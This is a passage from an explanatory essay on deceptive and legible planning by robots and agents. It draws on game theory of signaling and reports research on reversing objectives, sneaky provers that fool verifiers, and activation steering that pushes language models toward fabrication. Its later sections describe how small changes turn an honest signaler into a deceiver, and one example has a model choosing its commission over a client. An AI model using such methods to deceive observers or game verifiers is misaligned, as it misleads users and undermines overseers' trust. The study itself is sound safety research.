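| Concealment | The entropy of the observer's belief |
| Explicability | Minus the observer's belief that the agent is acting at random |

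With two goals, the second row again reverses the sign of the first, because the distance from certainty is proportional to the observer's belief in the decoy. Concealment needs a separate formula, as it does for the reaching hand. Miura and Zilberstein point out that an agent rewarded only for concealment could simply do nothing, so the reward must also include progress on the task.

Sreedharan and colleagues define deception in much the same way, as minus one times the posterior probability the observer gives the agent's true model, meaning its actual goals and abilities. Under this definition, explicable behaviour, which is behaviour that fits what the observer expects, can count as deceptive. If she has not thought of the agent's true model, she gives it no probability. Behaviour that fits her expectations then strengthens a false belief and earns the highest possible deception score.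 They suggest that one could call this a white lie, since its purpose is to make the interaction easier. A designer who wanted only to avoid surprising people could produce such behaviour without reversing any sign.

The types don't have to be goals. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's examples, a car approaches a crosswalk and the observer wonders whether it has detected a pedestrian. The most legible policy is to brake immediately until the car stops. The observer in this framework only watches, and in the basic version she sees every state and action. The agent must know how she updates her beliefs, but the framework doesn't require her to be naive.

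These assumptions make planning easier than in a full model of two agents reasoning about each other, but it is still hard. For an observer who follows Bayes' rule, Miura and Zilberstein ask whether any policy can earn a given total reward within a given number of steps. They prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. If the policy may depend only on the current state, the problem is still NP-hard, even when every action has only one possible result.

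The problem is hard because the observer's belief can store the agent's past choices. Miura and Zilberstein prove the hardness by turning a logical formula into a planning problem. Whenever the agent makes a variable false, the observer's belief in a matching type drops to zero and stays there. Her final belief therefore records all the agent's choices, and the agent earns its reward only if those choices make the formula true. This reward is neither legible nor deceptive in the usual sense, so the proof does not show that planning is equally hard for the four rewards in the table. The upper limit on memory applies to all four, and it is the same whether the agent wants the observer to be right or wrong.

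Much of the difference between the two complexity results probably comes from how the researchers measure the size of a problem. Miura and Zilberstein list every state and limit the number of steps, while Kulkarni and colleagues list only the facts, which can combine into exponentially many states, and set no limit on steps. The results don't show that Kulkarni and colleagues' problem is harder because their observer sees less. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, let the observer in the decision process miss some of what happens, and the problem remains PSPACE-complete.

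An exact algorithm exceeded the limit of one hour or 2 gigabytes of memory on some of Miura and Zilberstein's test problems. An approximate algorithm, which tries out actions in random simulations, did better than the ordinary task policy on every problem except one, where that policy was already the best. All of the timed problems rewarded the agent for being understood, so the tests don't measure how well the same algorithms would find deceptive policies.

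Lepers and colleagues' agent knows everything the observer sees and can choose when to be visible. In one maze it had three possible goals, and the observer could see only one row of cells. When the true goal was on the left, the agent went to the leftmost visible cell, stepped out of sight and came back several times before continuing to the goal. Appearing there made the left-hand goal seem more likely to the observer, and so did disappearing, because an agent heading elsewhere would probably have shown up in the next visible cell. These repeated appearances raised the cost of travel from 0.13 to 0.15, and a similar display for the middle goal raised it from 0.11 to 0.18.

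In another of their mazes, the agent was rewarded when the observer correctly predicted its next action, even if she was wrong about where it was. The agent kept choosing "down" and never reached the goal. The observer predicted "down" correctly each time, but only because she thought the agent was in a different part of the maze. Adding a penalty for each move solved the problem.

### Friends and enemies in one audience

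A footballer may want a teammate to know where the ball is going while an opponent guesses wrong. A single setting for the whole audience can't produce both results. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, extend their count of possible goals to two observers who receive different observations of the same actions.

In their example, two factories hold two packages each, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. This makes six possible pairs. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package comes from, while a hostile one can't tell the packages apart at all. If the truck takes one package from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the friend. If it takes both packages from the same factory, the friend knows exactly which pair it has, and the enemy still has six possibilities. The planner scores a plan by

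(goals possible for the enemy − goals possible for the friend) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of candidate goals. The second plan scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum, while the first scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4.

The planner can also guarantee a minimum level of hiding from the enemy and of revealing to the friend. If all goals are equally likely, and the plan leaves the enemy with at least k possible goals and the friend with at most j, then the enemy's chance of identifying the true goal is at most 1/k and the friend's is at least 1/j. This works only because the observers have different sensors. If they had the same sensors and the same starting beliefs, both would be left with the same possible goals, and every plan would score zero.

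Kulkarni and colleagues compared two ways of finding such plans. An exact optimization method achieved the highest scores on three small tasks but couldn't handle the other three, which were more complex. A search adapted from their earlier algorithm was faster and found shorter plans, but those plans scored somewhat lower. On the complex tasks, the search timed out on 7 of 90 problems. Its plans scored better than those from the earlier algorithm, which considered only one observer at a time. Some of the earlier algorithm's plans left the enemy better informed than the friend.

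A planner called DUBIOUS, which Yammanuru and colleagues presented in February 2026, brings mixed audiences to motion planning. Each observer sees one region of the floor and has a motive M between −1 and +1. A motive of +1 calls for full legibility and −1 for full illegibility, with weaker versions in between. The stated objective is to maximize

Σ M × legibility (for friendly observers) + Σ |M| × illegibility (for hostile observers)

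where each score covers only what that observer sees. Legibility and illegibility add up to one, so a hostile observer's term is |M| × (1 − legibility), which equals |M| + M × legibility. Since |M| does not depend on the path, the whole objective comes down to

constant + Σ M × legibility (for all observers)

This is the legible planner's score with a separate sign and weight for each person watching.

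The program that searches for the path doesn't maximize this sum directly. It has a separate setting for hostile observers, which the user chooses in advance. At +1, the program rewards their belief in a decoy, which is a label swap. At −1, it penalizes that belief, and Yammanuru and colleagues use this setting to keep the robot out of the hostile observer's sight. But if the robot has to cross the observer's region, the penalty favors paths that make the decoy look unlikely, which can reveal the true goal. In one of their scenes, the candidate goals lie in opposite directions and the robot can't avoid being seen. They expect the −1 setting to produce the straight path there, which is also the most legible one.

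The planner works best when one observer can see something the other can't. In a scene with partly overlapping views, a straight path had a legibility of 0.438 for both observers. With the decoy setting, the planner's path had a legibility of 0.539 for the friend and 0.294 for the enemy. The robot gave the friend most of her evidence before it entered the enemy's view.

Where one observer's region lies entirely inside the other's, there is much less room to treat them differently. The last column below applies the stated objective to the scores in the paper:

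| Observers | Path | Legibility to the friend | Legibility to the enemy | Stated objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend (+1) inside the view of an enemy (−0.25) | Straight | 0.431 | 0.442 | 0.57 |
| | DUBIOUS | 0.390 | 0.400 | 0.54 |
| Enemy (−1) inside the view of a friend (+0.25) | Straight | 0.442 | 0.431 | 0.68 |
| | DUBIOUS | 0.369 | 0.368 | 0.72 |

In both scenes, the two observers' scores fall by similar amounts. That trade is worthwhile in the second scene, where misleading the enemy matters four times as much as informing the friend. In the first scene, informing the friend matters four times as much, yet the planner still lowers the friend's score from 0.431 to 0.390. The robot would have done better on the stated objective by going straight. This can happen because the program rewards the robot for making the enemy believe in a decoy, which is not quite what the objective measures.

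Yammanuru and colleagues' scoring also has a problem when the observer sees nothing. They set her probability for the true goal to zero, which gives the path a perfect illegibility score of 1. But an observer who has seen nothing has no reason to rule out the true goal, so she would keep her prior, which is 1/n for n equally likely goals.

This affects their comparison of the two hostile settings. In the scene with partly overlapping views, the avoiding path scored zero for legibility to the enemy and the decoy path scored 0.294, and they judged avoidance more successful. If there were three equally likely goals, an enemy who kept her prior would give the true goal a probability of 0.33, so the decoy path would hide it better. With four goals, that probability would be 0.25, and avoidance would still hide the goal better.

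Even the prior may be the wrong figure if the enemy knows which routes cross her region, because she could see an empty stretch of floor and conclude that the robot had gone another way. The observer in Lepers and colleagues' maze similarly learned something when the agent failed to appear.

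## What can an observer learn who knows the signals may be false?

When a robot's hand swings toward the left-hand bottle, a naive observer concludes that this bottle is the robot's goal. Someone who has worked beside the robot for a month may know that it swings the wrong way one time in ten. She can still learn from the swing by allowing for how often it is false. If she knows exactly how the robot behaves for each goal, its motion cannot mislead her on average.

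### An observer with the right model

Suppose the observer knows the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each behaviour under each goal, but doesn't know which goal the agent has this time. The naive observer estimates these probabilities from path costs, but this observer puts the true ones into Bayes' rule. That makes her calibrated, meaning that when she gives a goal a probability of 0.9, it is the true goal nine times in ten.

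One measure of what she learns is the rise in the logarithm of the probability she gives to the true goal. By Bayes' rule,

log [P(G_true | behaviour) / P(G_true)] = log [P(behaviour | G_true) / P(behaviour)]

where P(behaviour) is the overall probability of that behaviour across all the goals. The gain is negative when the agent does something that is less common for this goal than overall. But an agent with this goal rarely does such things, so they count for less in the average:

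average gain = Σ P(behaviour | G_true) × log [P(behaviour | G_true) / P(behaviour)]

For each goal, this sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it cannot be negative. The gain averaged over all goals equals the mutual information between behaviour and goal, the quantity that Strouse and colleagues added to their agent's reward.

Now suppose the observer starts from the right priors but has the wrong model of the agent. Her average gain becomes

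mutual information − average divergence of her posterior from the correct one

The second term measures how much she loses by being wrong about the agent. A deceiver can mislead her on average only by making this loss larger than the mutual information, so deception depends on her mistake. Watching the hand more closely won't protect her if she keeps interpreting its motion with the wrong model.

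A calibrated observer can still be wrong on a particular occasion. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, counts a message as deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have. By this definition, an agent can deceive even a receiver whose beliefs are statistically correct. Sobel also points out that nobody can deceive a receiver who ignores the message. A calibrated observer can always ignore what she sees, so watching a given policy can't lower her expected payoff if she acts sensibly on her beliefs.

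### Lying some of the time

Take two equally likely goals and an agent that conveys the true one with probability q. The observer sees only which way the hand has swung by the middle of the reach. If she knows q, she gives the conveyed goal a probability of q, and on average she learns

1 − H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

At q = 0.9, an honest swing raises her belief in the true goal from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.848 bits. A false swing lowers it to 0.1, a loss of 2.322 bits. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.53 bits.

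The last column of the table shows what happens to a naive observer who is always 95 percent sure of the conveyed goal:

| Chance that the agent conveys the true goal (q) | Average gain of an observer who knows q | Average gain of the naive observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.93 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | −2.26 |
| 0 | 1 | −3.32 |

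The naive observer does almost as well as the calibrated one when lies are rare. She begins to lose on average once the agent is honest less than about 78 percent of the time, although most of its signals are still true at that point.

With two equally likely goals, the calibrated observer learns least from an agent that lies half the time. An agent that always lies gives her a full bit, as Alice's reliable feints would. Sobel similarly argues that an audience can still learn from lies it fully anticipates. With more than two goals, the observer can't always identify the true goal from a lie. If there are three equally likely goals and the agent always conveys one of the two false ones at random, she can rule out only the conveyed goal. She learns 0.58 of the 1.58 bits she would need to identify the true one.

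The observer also has to know that the robot is lying. Suppose she thinks a new robot is equally likely to be always honest or always lying. Its first swing then gives her no information about the goal. But once the hand reaches the goal, she knows which kind of robot it is and can read every later swing correctly. A robot that has to deceive the same person repeatedly therefore needs to vary its signals.

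### Six reaches in a row

Dragan and colleagues analysed repeated deception as a game. In each round, the robot either conveys its true goal or conveys the decoy, and the person either trusts the motion or assumes the opposite. She wins a point if she infers the true goal and loses one if she doesn't, and the robot's score is minus hers. If she trusts with probability t, her average score per round is

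(2t − 1) × (2q − 1)

If q is above one half, the observer can gain on average by always trusting the signal, and if q is below one half, by always distrusting it. The robot can prevent this only by setting q to exactly one half, which makes her average gain zero whatever she does. In equilibrium she also trusts half the time, because the robot could exploit any consistent bias. This is the row of the table in which a calibrated observer learns nothing. In this game, a deceiver can at most conceal information from an observer who knows its policy.

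Their seventh study tested whether people adapt in this way. Participants watched a dot move in six scenes. The dot paused halfway along each path so that they could name its goal, then continued to the end, which showed them whether they had been right. The researchers recruited 60 people online and kept the 51 who passed a control question. One group saw an exaggerated path toward the decoy every time, and another saw an ambiguous path every time. A third group saw an exaggerated path first, when nobody would expect a trick, and then a random mixture of deceptive and legible paths.

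In the first round, the exaggerated path fooled everyone who saw it, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40 percent. The exaggerated path then became less effective, and by the sixth round it fooled significantly fewer people than the ambiguous path did. Over all six rounds the two did not differ significantly, which Dragan and colleagues attribute to the small number of people and rounds.

The mixed strategy produced significantly more wrong answers than either of the others. People in this group kept trusting the motion, and were wrong more often when it was deceptive. But the result probably overstates how well the strategy works. The mixture happened to contain four deceptive paths and two legible ones, so someone who always believed the motion would have been wrong four times out of six. If a fair coin had chosen each path after the first round, that person would have been wrong 3.5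 times on average. Dragan and colleagues expect that over many more rounds the mixed and ambiguous strategies would become indistinguishable, each misleading people about half the time.

### Observers that learn

Cao and colleagues ran a much longer contest between programs. Their observer was a neural network that had first trained on honest trips across a grid with five candidate goals. On each new trip it saw roughly the first half of the path and predicted the goal. Afterwards it saw the whole path and the true goal, and adjusted itself to reduce

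−log P(G_true | path)

This is the same measure as before with its sign changed, so training rewards the network for moving its posterior closer to the correct one.

An established deceptive planner did well at first because the network had encountered little deception. But the planner kept taking largely the same paths, and over 400 trips the network gave the true goal a steadily higher probability. By the last trip, the network identified the goal early in the path. In another test, simulated pirates chased the agent by heading for whichever goal the network rated most likely, and they caught it more often as the network gained experience.

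An observer who learns can still be miscalibrated. In the same experiments, a planner that kept changing its behaviour remained much more successful at deceiving the observer. Her average gain can't fall below zero if she knows the agent's current policy, but what she has learned from past trips may describe a policy the agent no longer follows.

An observer may also be able to detect deception before seeing where the agent ends up. *Deception Under the Veil of Noise* (Noor and Payró, 2026) models a predator that approaches its prey under cover of forest noise. When the forest is safe, each sound is independent of the last. A predator adds noise of its own as it comes closer, and the prey must decide from the sequence of sounds whether to stay vigilant. In equilibrium, a mark of deception is that streaks become more likely to continue the longer they last.

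This kind of detection requires the observer to have some idea of what a deceiver would do. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) deals with players who can't model an opponent that reasons more deeply than they do. In its example games, the deeper reasoner first gives the other player a false belief and then exploits it without being detected. The proposed defence is for the other player to watch for behaviour that doesn't fit her model, which she can do even if she can't work out what her opponent is doing.

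### A cautious opponent

An observer can also protect herself without estimating any probabilities. In *The Eater and the Mover Game*, Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues (2023) describe a contest on a grid with two piles of bananas. The Mover is heading for one pile and wants as many bananas as possible left there when it arrives. After each of its steps, the Eater eats one banana from either pile or half a banana from each. The Eater doesn't know which pile is the true goal, so it tries to do as well as it can in the worse of the two possible cases.

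Every step the Mover takes is either ambiguous, changing its distance to both piles equally, or explicit, bringing it closer to one pile and further from the other. After an explicit step, the Eater eats from the pile the Mover has just approached. After an ambiguous step, the Eater adds, for each pile, the number of bananas already eaten there to the number of steps the Mover still needs to reach it. It then eats from the pile with the lower total, or from both if the totals are equal.

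Against this Eater, the Mover should take a shortest path with all the ambiguous steps first. If the two piles start with equal totals, each ambiguous step saves the Mover half a banana compared with an Eater that knows the goal. Feinting toward the decoy does not help. A feint may save up to one banana on later ambiguous steps, but the Mover has to undo it with an extra explicit step toward its true goal, and the Eater gets a banana on that step, which is at least as much as the feint saved.

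In Rostobaya and colleagues' simulated example, the Eater takes four bananas from the true pile if the Mover is ambiguous first, five if the Mover makes its explicit steps first, and six if it exaggerates toward the decoy. This reverses the order in the third study by Dragan and colleagues, where exaggeration misled the most viewers. Those viewers only had to name a goal, whereas the Eater acts at every step and hedges.

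The Eater's caution can leave it with fewer bananas. Rostobaya and colleagues also tried an Eater that took half from each pile after every ambiguous step. From one starting point, this simpler Eater got seven bananas instead of six when the goal was one pile, but only 1.5 instead of three when the goal was the other. Rostobaya and colleagues attribute the failure of exaggeration to the cautious Eater's worst-case objective, so their result doesn't show that feints fail against an opponent who is willing to gamble.

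### When a false signal costs too much

So far, the observer has had to know how often the agent lies. She may not need to know this if lying adds more to the cost of the agent's path than telling the truth does. In the two-bottle scene, making her 95 percent sure of a bottle by the middle of the reach adds 2.47 to the cost of the path if the robot is going to that bottle and 9.87 if it is going to the other one.

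Suppose either robot would gain an amount v, in the same units, if the observer believed it was heading for the left-hand bottle. There are three cases:

| Gain from being believed (v) | Who swings to the left | What a calibrated observer concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2.47 | Neither robot | She never sees the swing |
| Between 2.47 and 9.87 | Only the robot going left | The swing is proof |
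| More than 9.87 | Both robots | The swing is no evidence |

In the middle case, the observer can believe the swing even if she doesn't trust the robot. She needs to know only what the robot gives up by swinging and roughly what it stands to gain. She also learns something if the robot doesn't swing, since a robot going left would have.

The two curves used to calculate these costs meet at the midpoint but differ slightly before it, so an attentive observer could tell them apart early. The argument is the same if both hands move to the midpoint in a straight line, which makes the first half of the reach identical and the costs 2 and 8.

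Economists call this costly signaling. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how an employer can learn from applicants' education even if it does nothing for their productivity. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Counting effort as well as money, y units of education cost the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers find it worthwhile to qualify, and the employer's belief that education indicates productivity turns out to be correct. Spence calls it a critical assumption that the signal costs less for those with more ability, because otherwise everyone would invest in it equally and the employer could not tell them apart.

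Any y* in that range separates the two groups, but a higher one makes the productive workers pay more without telling the employer anything new. The same is true of the swinging hand. If the observer is convinced only when the hand is X units to the left at the midpoint, where X is at least one half, the costs are

honest: 2.47 × (X − ½)²
false: 2.47 × (X + ½)²

For any gain v, the observer can choose an X that deters the false signal but not the honest one. If v is 40, the hand has to be more than 3.5 units to the left, and the honest robot gives up about 22.6 of that gain to be believed. A larger gain therefore requires a more exaggerated reach, but people who watched very exaggerated reaches tended to think that the robot was heading for neither goal.

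The relevant comparison is between two robots sending the same signal from the same starting point. If the hand starts opposite the left-hand bottle, a convincing swing to the left costs 5.55 when honest and 15.42 when false. A convincing swing to the right costs 0.62 when honest and 5.55 when false. With a gain of 8, the observer could rely on a swing to the left but not on one to the right.

Biologists developed a similar idea to explain displays such as the peacock's train. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle holds that a signal of quality is honest because only a high-quality animal can bear its cost. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* recounts that this remained contested until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model, from which he concluded that any character that signals quality must be a handicap. That conclusion is too strong, because the costs that signallers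 actually incur at equilibrium are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, according to a later review, *The Handicap Principle*. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) offer an alternative explanation in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*.

The reaching-hand example supports the critics. At X = ½, the honest robot makes an ordinary straight reach at no extra cost, while imitating it would add 2.47 to the other robot's cost. The straight reach is therefore an honest signal if being believed is worth less than 2.47 to the other robot. Conversely, a large cost is not evidence of honesty if it is the same for both robots.

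### When a false signal costs nothing

A robot could instead signal its goal with a light. Pointing the light at the wrong bottle takes no more effort than pointing it at the right one, so the signal is what economists call cheap talk. An arm movement is also close to cheap talk if the robot has time and battery power to spare.

Whether cheap talk is informative depends on what the two sides want. If their interests coincide, the robot has no reason to lie and the observer can believe the light. If their interests are directly opposed, an informative signal can't last. Crawford (2019) explains in *Deceived while Rational?* that the receiver would use the information to help herself, which would hurt the sender. The sender would therefore do better to make the signal uninformative, and in equilibrium the receiver ignores it.

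*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case in between, where the sender knows a number that matters to both sides but would like the receiver to act as if it were somewhat different. In every equilibrium, the sender divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval the number falls in. A robot that would like people to wait a little longer than they would choose to might credibly announce "soon" or "not soon", but not a number of seconds. More precise messages become possible as the two sides' preferences grow closer. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyzes the intermediate case in which lying is possible but penalized.

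People don't behave quite as these models predict. Crawford describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it, and a receiver then chose a number. The receiver wanted to match the true number, while the sender wanted the choice to be higher by 0, 1 or 2. When the difference was 2, the receiver should have ignored the message and always chosen 3. Senders did exaggerate, but they were more truthful than in any equilibrium, and receivers believed them more than they should have. The receivers knew what the senders wanted, so knowing that someone has a motive to lie is not enough to make an observer trust their signals the right amount.

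Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) explains how the Allies could feint at Calais before landing in Normandy, although the Germans knew that an enemy might mislead them. Crawford argues that people start by taking a message at face value and then reason only a step or two further. In some of the cases he models, rational players exploit less sophisticated ones without being fooled themselves.

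When a sender can lie without a direct penalty, concern for its reputation can sometimes keep its signals honest. Spence notes that signaling costs take the place of a reputation for people who enter the market too rarely to build one. A robot that meets the same colleague every day could lose her trust by lying, and lose the benefit of every later signal. But its reputation protects her only while it is worth more to the robot than a single successful lie. Crawford mentions an earlier model by Sobel in which the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. The friend always tells the truth, and the enemy does too until it has a chance to lie that is worth losing its reputation for.

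## How little does it take to turn a signaling agent into a deceiver?

An agent built to signal honestly has a model of what people will infer from its behaviour, which is much of what a deceiver needs. Unlike the enemy in Sobel's model, it has no plan to lie, but a small change can make it use its model of people to mislead them. The change might come from a programmer's mistake, a user with access to the settings, an attacker who can edit the code, or training that rewards the wrong thing.

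### Four places to reverse a planner

| What changes | Likeliest cause | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the belief term | A programming accident | An attacker with the code; a user, if the sign is a setting |
| Goal to convey | A user with access to the setting | A program that updates one goal but not the other |
| Friend-or-foe label of an observer | A user, or an outsider who fools the robot's recognition | A designer who misjudges whether two parties compete |
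| Observer model | An unnoticed error, or training on unrepresentative people | An attacker who hides or adds an object |

A sign error is easy to make. Many optimization programs can only minimize, so a programmer who wants to maximize a score has to minimize its negative, and a later edit can drop the minus sign or add a second one. The mistake is harder to notice when it affects only part of the objective. Suppose a planner maximizes legibility minus a penalty for effort. If the whole expression changes sign, the planner favors wasted effort as well as false beliefs, and the arm flails. If only the legibility term changes sign, the arm still moves smoothly and efficiently, but its motion suggests the wrong bottle.

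Dragan and Srinivasa's capped planner would always fail in the second way. Their cap on the cost of a path is separate from the score, so it still applies when the score changes sign. The cap is meant to prevent absurd exaggeration, but it would also keep an accidental deceiver looking competent.

With two goals, swapping the goal label has the same effect as reversing the sign, and a user is more likely to do it. Any interface that lets someone choose the goal to convey separately from the goal to reach can already be used to deceive. It also allows a different accident when the goal changes mid-motion. If a person takes the right-hand bottle while a robot is reaching for it, the robot may switch to the left-hand one. If the program updates the endpoint but not the goal to convey, the robot keeps signaling "right" while it reaches left.

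The friend-or-foe label matters when a planner treats observers differently. Yammanuru and colleagues' planner takes a number between −1 and +1 for each observer. Strouse and colleagues assume that Alice knows in advance whether Bob is a friend or a foe, and they set the sign of her information term according to whether the two will share rewards or compete for them. Someone without access to the software could exploit such a label by making the robot mistake a colleague for an opponent. The planner would still work as designed, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

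An error in the observer model can mislead people even when every sign and label is right. In the row of three bottles one unit apart, the hand starts opposite the middle one, which is the true goal. If the robot's camera misses the right-hand bottle, the planner moves the hand to the right, away from the only decoy on its list. Once the hand has moved one unit, the planner calculates a posterior of 0.73 for the middle bottle. A naive observer who can see all three bottles gives the middle one 0.24 and the right-hand one 0.67. The planner counts the motion as a success even though the observer has inferred the wrong goal.

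### Before and after training

A planner that computes a new path for every movement will deceive on the first reach after its sign changes, but a trained agent won't, because its reward has no effect after training. Someone who stole the trained, cooperative Alice and made β negative would see no change in her behaviour. They would have to retrain her with the negative β, and even that doesn't always work.

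Some learned agents are easier to reverse. Persiani and Hellström's legible agent adds α log P to the value of each action when it chooses, so a negative α would take effect immediately. If a model has been trained to behave in two ways, a prompt can also switch it between them.

Training can also produce unintended concealment that can't be traced to a faulty line of code. A negative β may do this, for example, when designers want only transferable skills.

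### Reversed objectives in practice

A sign error of this kind once spoiled a training run at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, to write what people like. People compared possible continuations, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its prediction r became the reward. A penalty kept the writing close to ordinary language:

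reward = r − β × (drift from the original model)

When the method worked, 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach the model to write cheerful continuations. People preferred these to the original model's continuations 88 percent of the time.

Then the team reorganized its code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The model therefore still wrote natural language, but training now pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings. The instructions told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, and soon the model wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished.

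In this failure, the system still worked competently, but toward the opposite goal, and the limit on how strange its output could be still held. Anyone who read the output could see the problem. A robot's reach that suggests the wrong bottle is easier to miss, since some players in the bottle game attributed the misleading motion to the mechanics of the robot's arm.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, recounts how Urbina and colleagues reversed the objective of a drug-design program in 2022 as a warning. The program normally penalizes predicted toxicity, and they made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours, it produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules. Nobody made or tested any of them, so the demonstration shows how easily people with access to such a program can redirect it, not how dangerous the molecules are. The program could search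 for toxicity because its designers had taught it to recognize toxicity in order to avoid it. A robot's observer model can be misused in the same way.

In the third case, researchers built the reversal into the training itself. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had a large language model, the prover, write solutions to grade-school math problems. A smaller model, the verifier, judged whether each solution was correct. They call a solution legible if it is easy to check, and they cite the robotics work on legible motion as a related use of the word. The prompt assigned the prover a role, helpful or sneaky. If the verifier scored a solution above average, the prover's reward was

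(+1 if correct, −1 if wrong) × (+1 if helpful, −1 if sneaky) × verifier's score

and any other solution earned −1. The role in the prompt therefore sets the sign. Both roles have to convince the verifier, so the arrangement resembles a label swap more than a reversed belief term: the sneaky prover still tries to make the verifier believe "correct", but about a wrong answer.

The same weights learned both the helpful and the sneaky role. Over successive rounds, the sneaky solutions went from several obvious mistakes to subtle flaws, such as one incorrect step in turning words into an equation. People with 45 seconds per solution became worse at judging the sneaky solutions and better at judging the helpful ones, though the result for sneaky solutions comes from a pilot study whose design Kirchner and colleagues consider flawed. The sneaky prover also needed thousands of training steps that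 rewarded it for fooling the verifier. The experiment shows that a prompt can be the only difference between an honest explainer and a dishonest one, but it doesn't show that an honest explainer will learn to deceive on its own.

In a variant with no roles, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover eventually learned to win approval for wrong answers, and they ended each round when fewer than 20 percent of its answers were correct. Leaving correctness out of the reward was enough to cause this, without reversing any part of it. Retraining the verifier on these solutions generally delayed the drop in accuracy, and some verifiers eventually withstood 8,000 training steps. The equivalent mistake with a robot would be to reward it for making observers confident without checking that they are confident about the right goal.

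### Honesty directions in language models

Language models have no line of code for honesty, but researchers have found something that works a little like a sign. A model passes text through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record these numbers while the model is being honest and while it is being deceptive, and take the average difference. The result is a direction, and they can add some multiple λ of it while the model writes:

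activations → activations + λ × direction

The sign of λ determines whether the intervention pushes the model toward or away from honesty. It requires no retraining but needs access to the model's internals, so only the developer or an attacker with the weights can use it.

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, derived such a direction from 200 pairs of prompts and applied it to six layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model they had told to lie. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, took directions from cases where the larger Llama-3.1-70B had orders to deceive and tested them in cases where it had only an incentive to. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for fabrication (stating falsehoods) and for omission. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) describes an intervention that pushed agents only toward honesty,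 and only in runs where a predictor forecast deception.

| Study | Measure | No push | Toward honesty | Toward deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Honest answers when told to lie | 20% | 60% | 0% |
| Luikham | Fabrication score | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 |
| Luikham | Omission score | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 |
| *Before Agent Tells The Lie* | Honest outcomes | 50.0% | 71.6% | – |

The jump in fabrication from 6.2 to 84.8 is the most worrying result, because the model rarely made things up until Luikham added the direction. Subtracting the same direction nearly eliminated fabrication.

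### Is a model's honesty a single setting?

One could object that the comparison with a planner is too simple. A programmer made the planner's honesty depend on one sign, but a language model's honesty comes from training that shaped billions of weights, so there's no reason to expect a single control for it.

Huan and colleagues found separate directions for white lies and malicious lies, and for omission and outright falsehood. Luikham compared the directions for instructed and uninstructed fabrication and found a similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical and chance is about 0.01. Directions from uninstructed cases were also less reliable. When the model was instructed to be honest, the direction for uninstructed fabrication raised the model's score only to 22.4. Random directions made 35 percent of fabricated answers honest, compared with 97 percent for the best real direction, so part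 of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model.

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, failed to steer models of at most 7 billion parameters into or out of deception. A simple classifier could detect deception from the activations, but adding the deception direction to an honest run produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a deceptive run produced no truths in eight. Eight attempts are few. Nyoma also changed only one layer, while Huan and colleagues changed six and Luikham fourteen, which may explain the different results. Model size probably doesn't explain them, because Huan and colleagues tested a model with 7 billion parameters and their findings were similar.

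Although honesty in these models is not one parameter, an attacker needs only one control that works well enough, even if it misses some kinds of lie and has side effects. In Huan and colleagues' tests, a half-strength push toward lying lowered the model's accuracy on a general knowledge exam from 61 to 57 percent, a loss that an attacker might accept. Prompting the model to lie is easier than altering its activations, and it made their model lie 80 percent of the time before any such change.

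### Ability and inclination

Being able to deceive is also different from being inclined to. A legible planner can calculate a misleading path but never takes one. Nyoma found that a small model that lied readily in a role-play gave in to social pressure alone on only 1 of 27 facts it knew. Luikham's low score for fabrication under an incentive also suggests that a model able to deceive may not be inclined to, but the same model often left out inconvenient facts, with an omission score of 49.7.

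A model can also be undecided about whether to deceive partway through a single answer. *The Point of No Return* (2026) traces models' written reasoning to the sentence at which they commit to deceiving. In one example, a model acting as an investment adviser wavers between the client's interest and its own commission, then chooses the option that pays it more and justifies the choice as good for the client. Until that commitment, the model could still have chosen honesty, so a fairly weak push at the right moment might be enough to make it deceive.

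In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) used only instructions to change how language models played Werewolf, a game in which six villagers try to identify two hidden werewolves by discussion and voting. The villagers include a Seer, who secretly learns another player's role each night, and a Doctor, who protects someone from attack. In each test, one player kept its role but was told instead either to survive at any cost or to make its own team lose. Four models played 30 games for each combination of role and objective.

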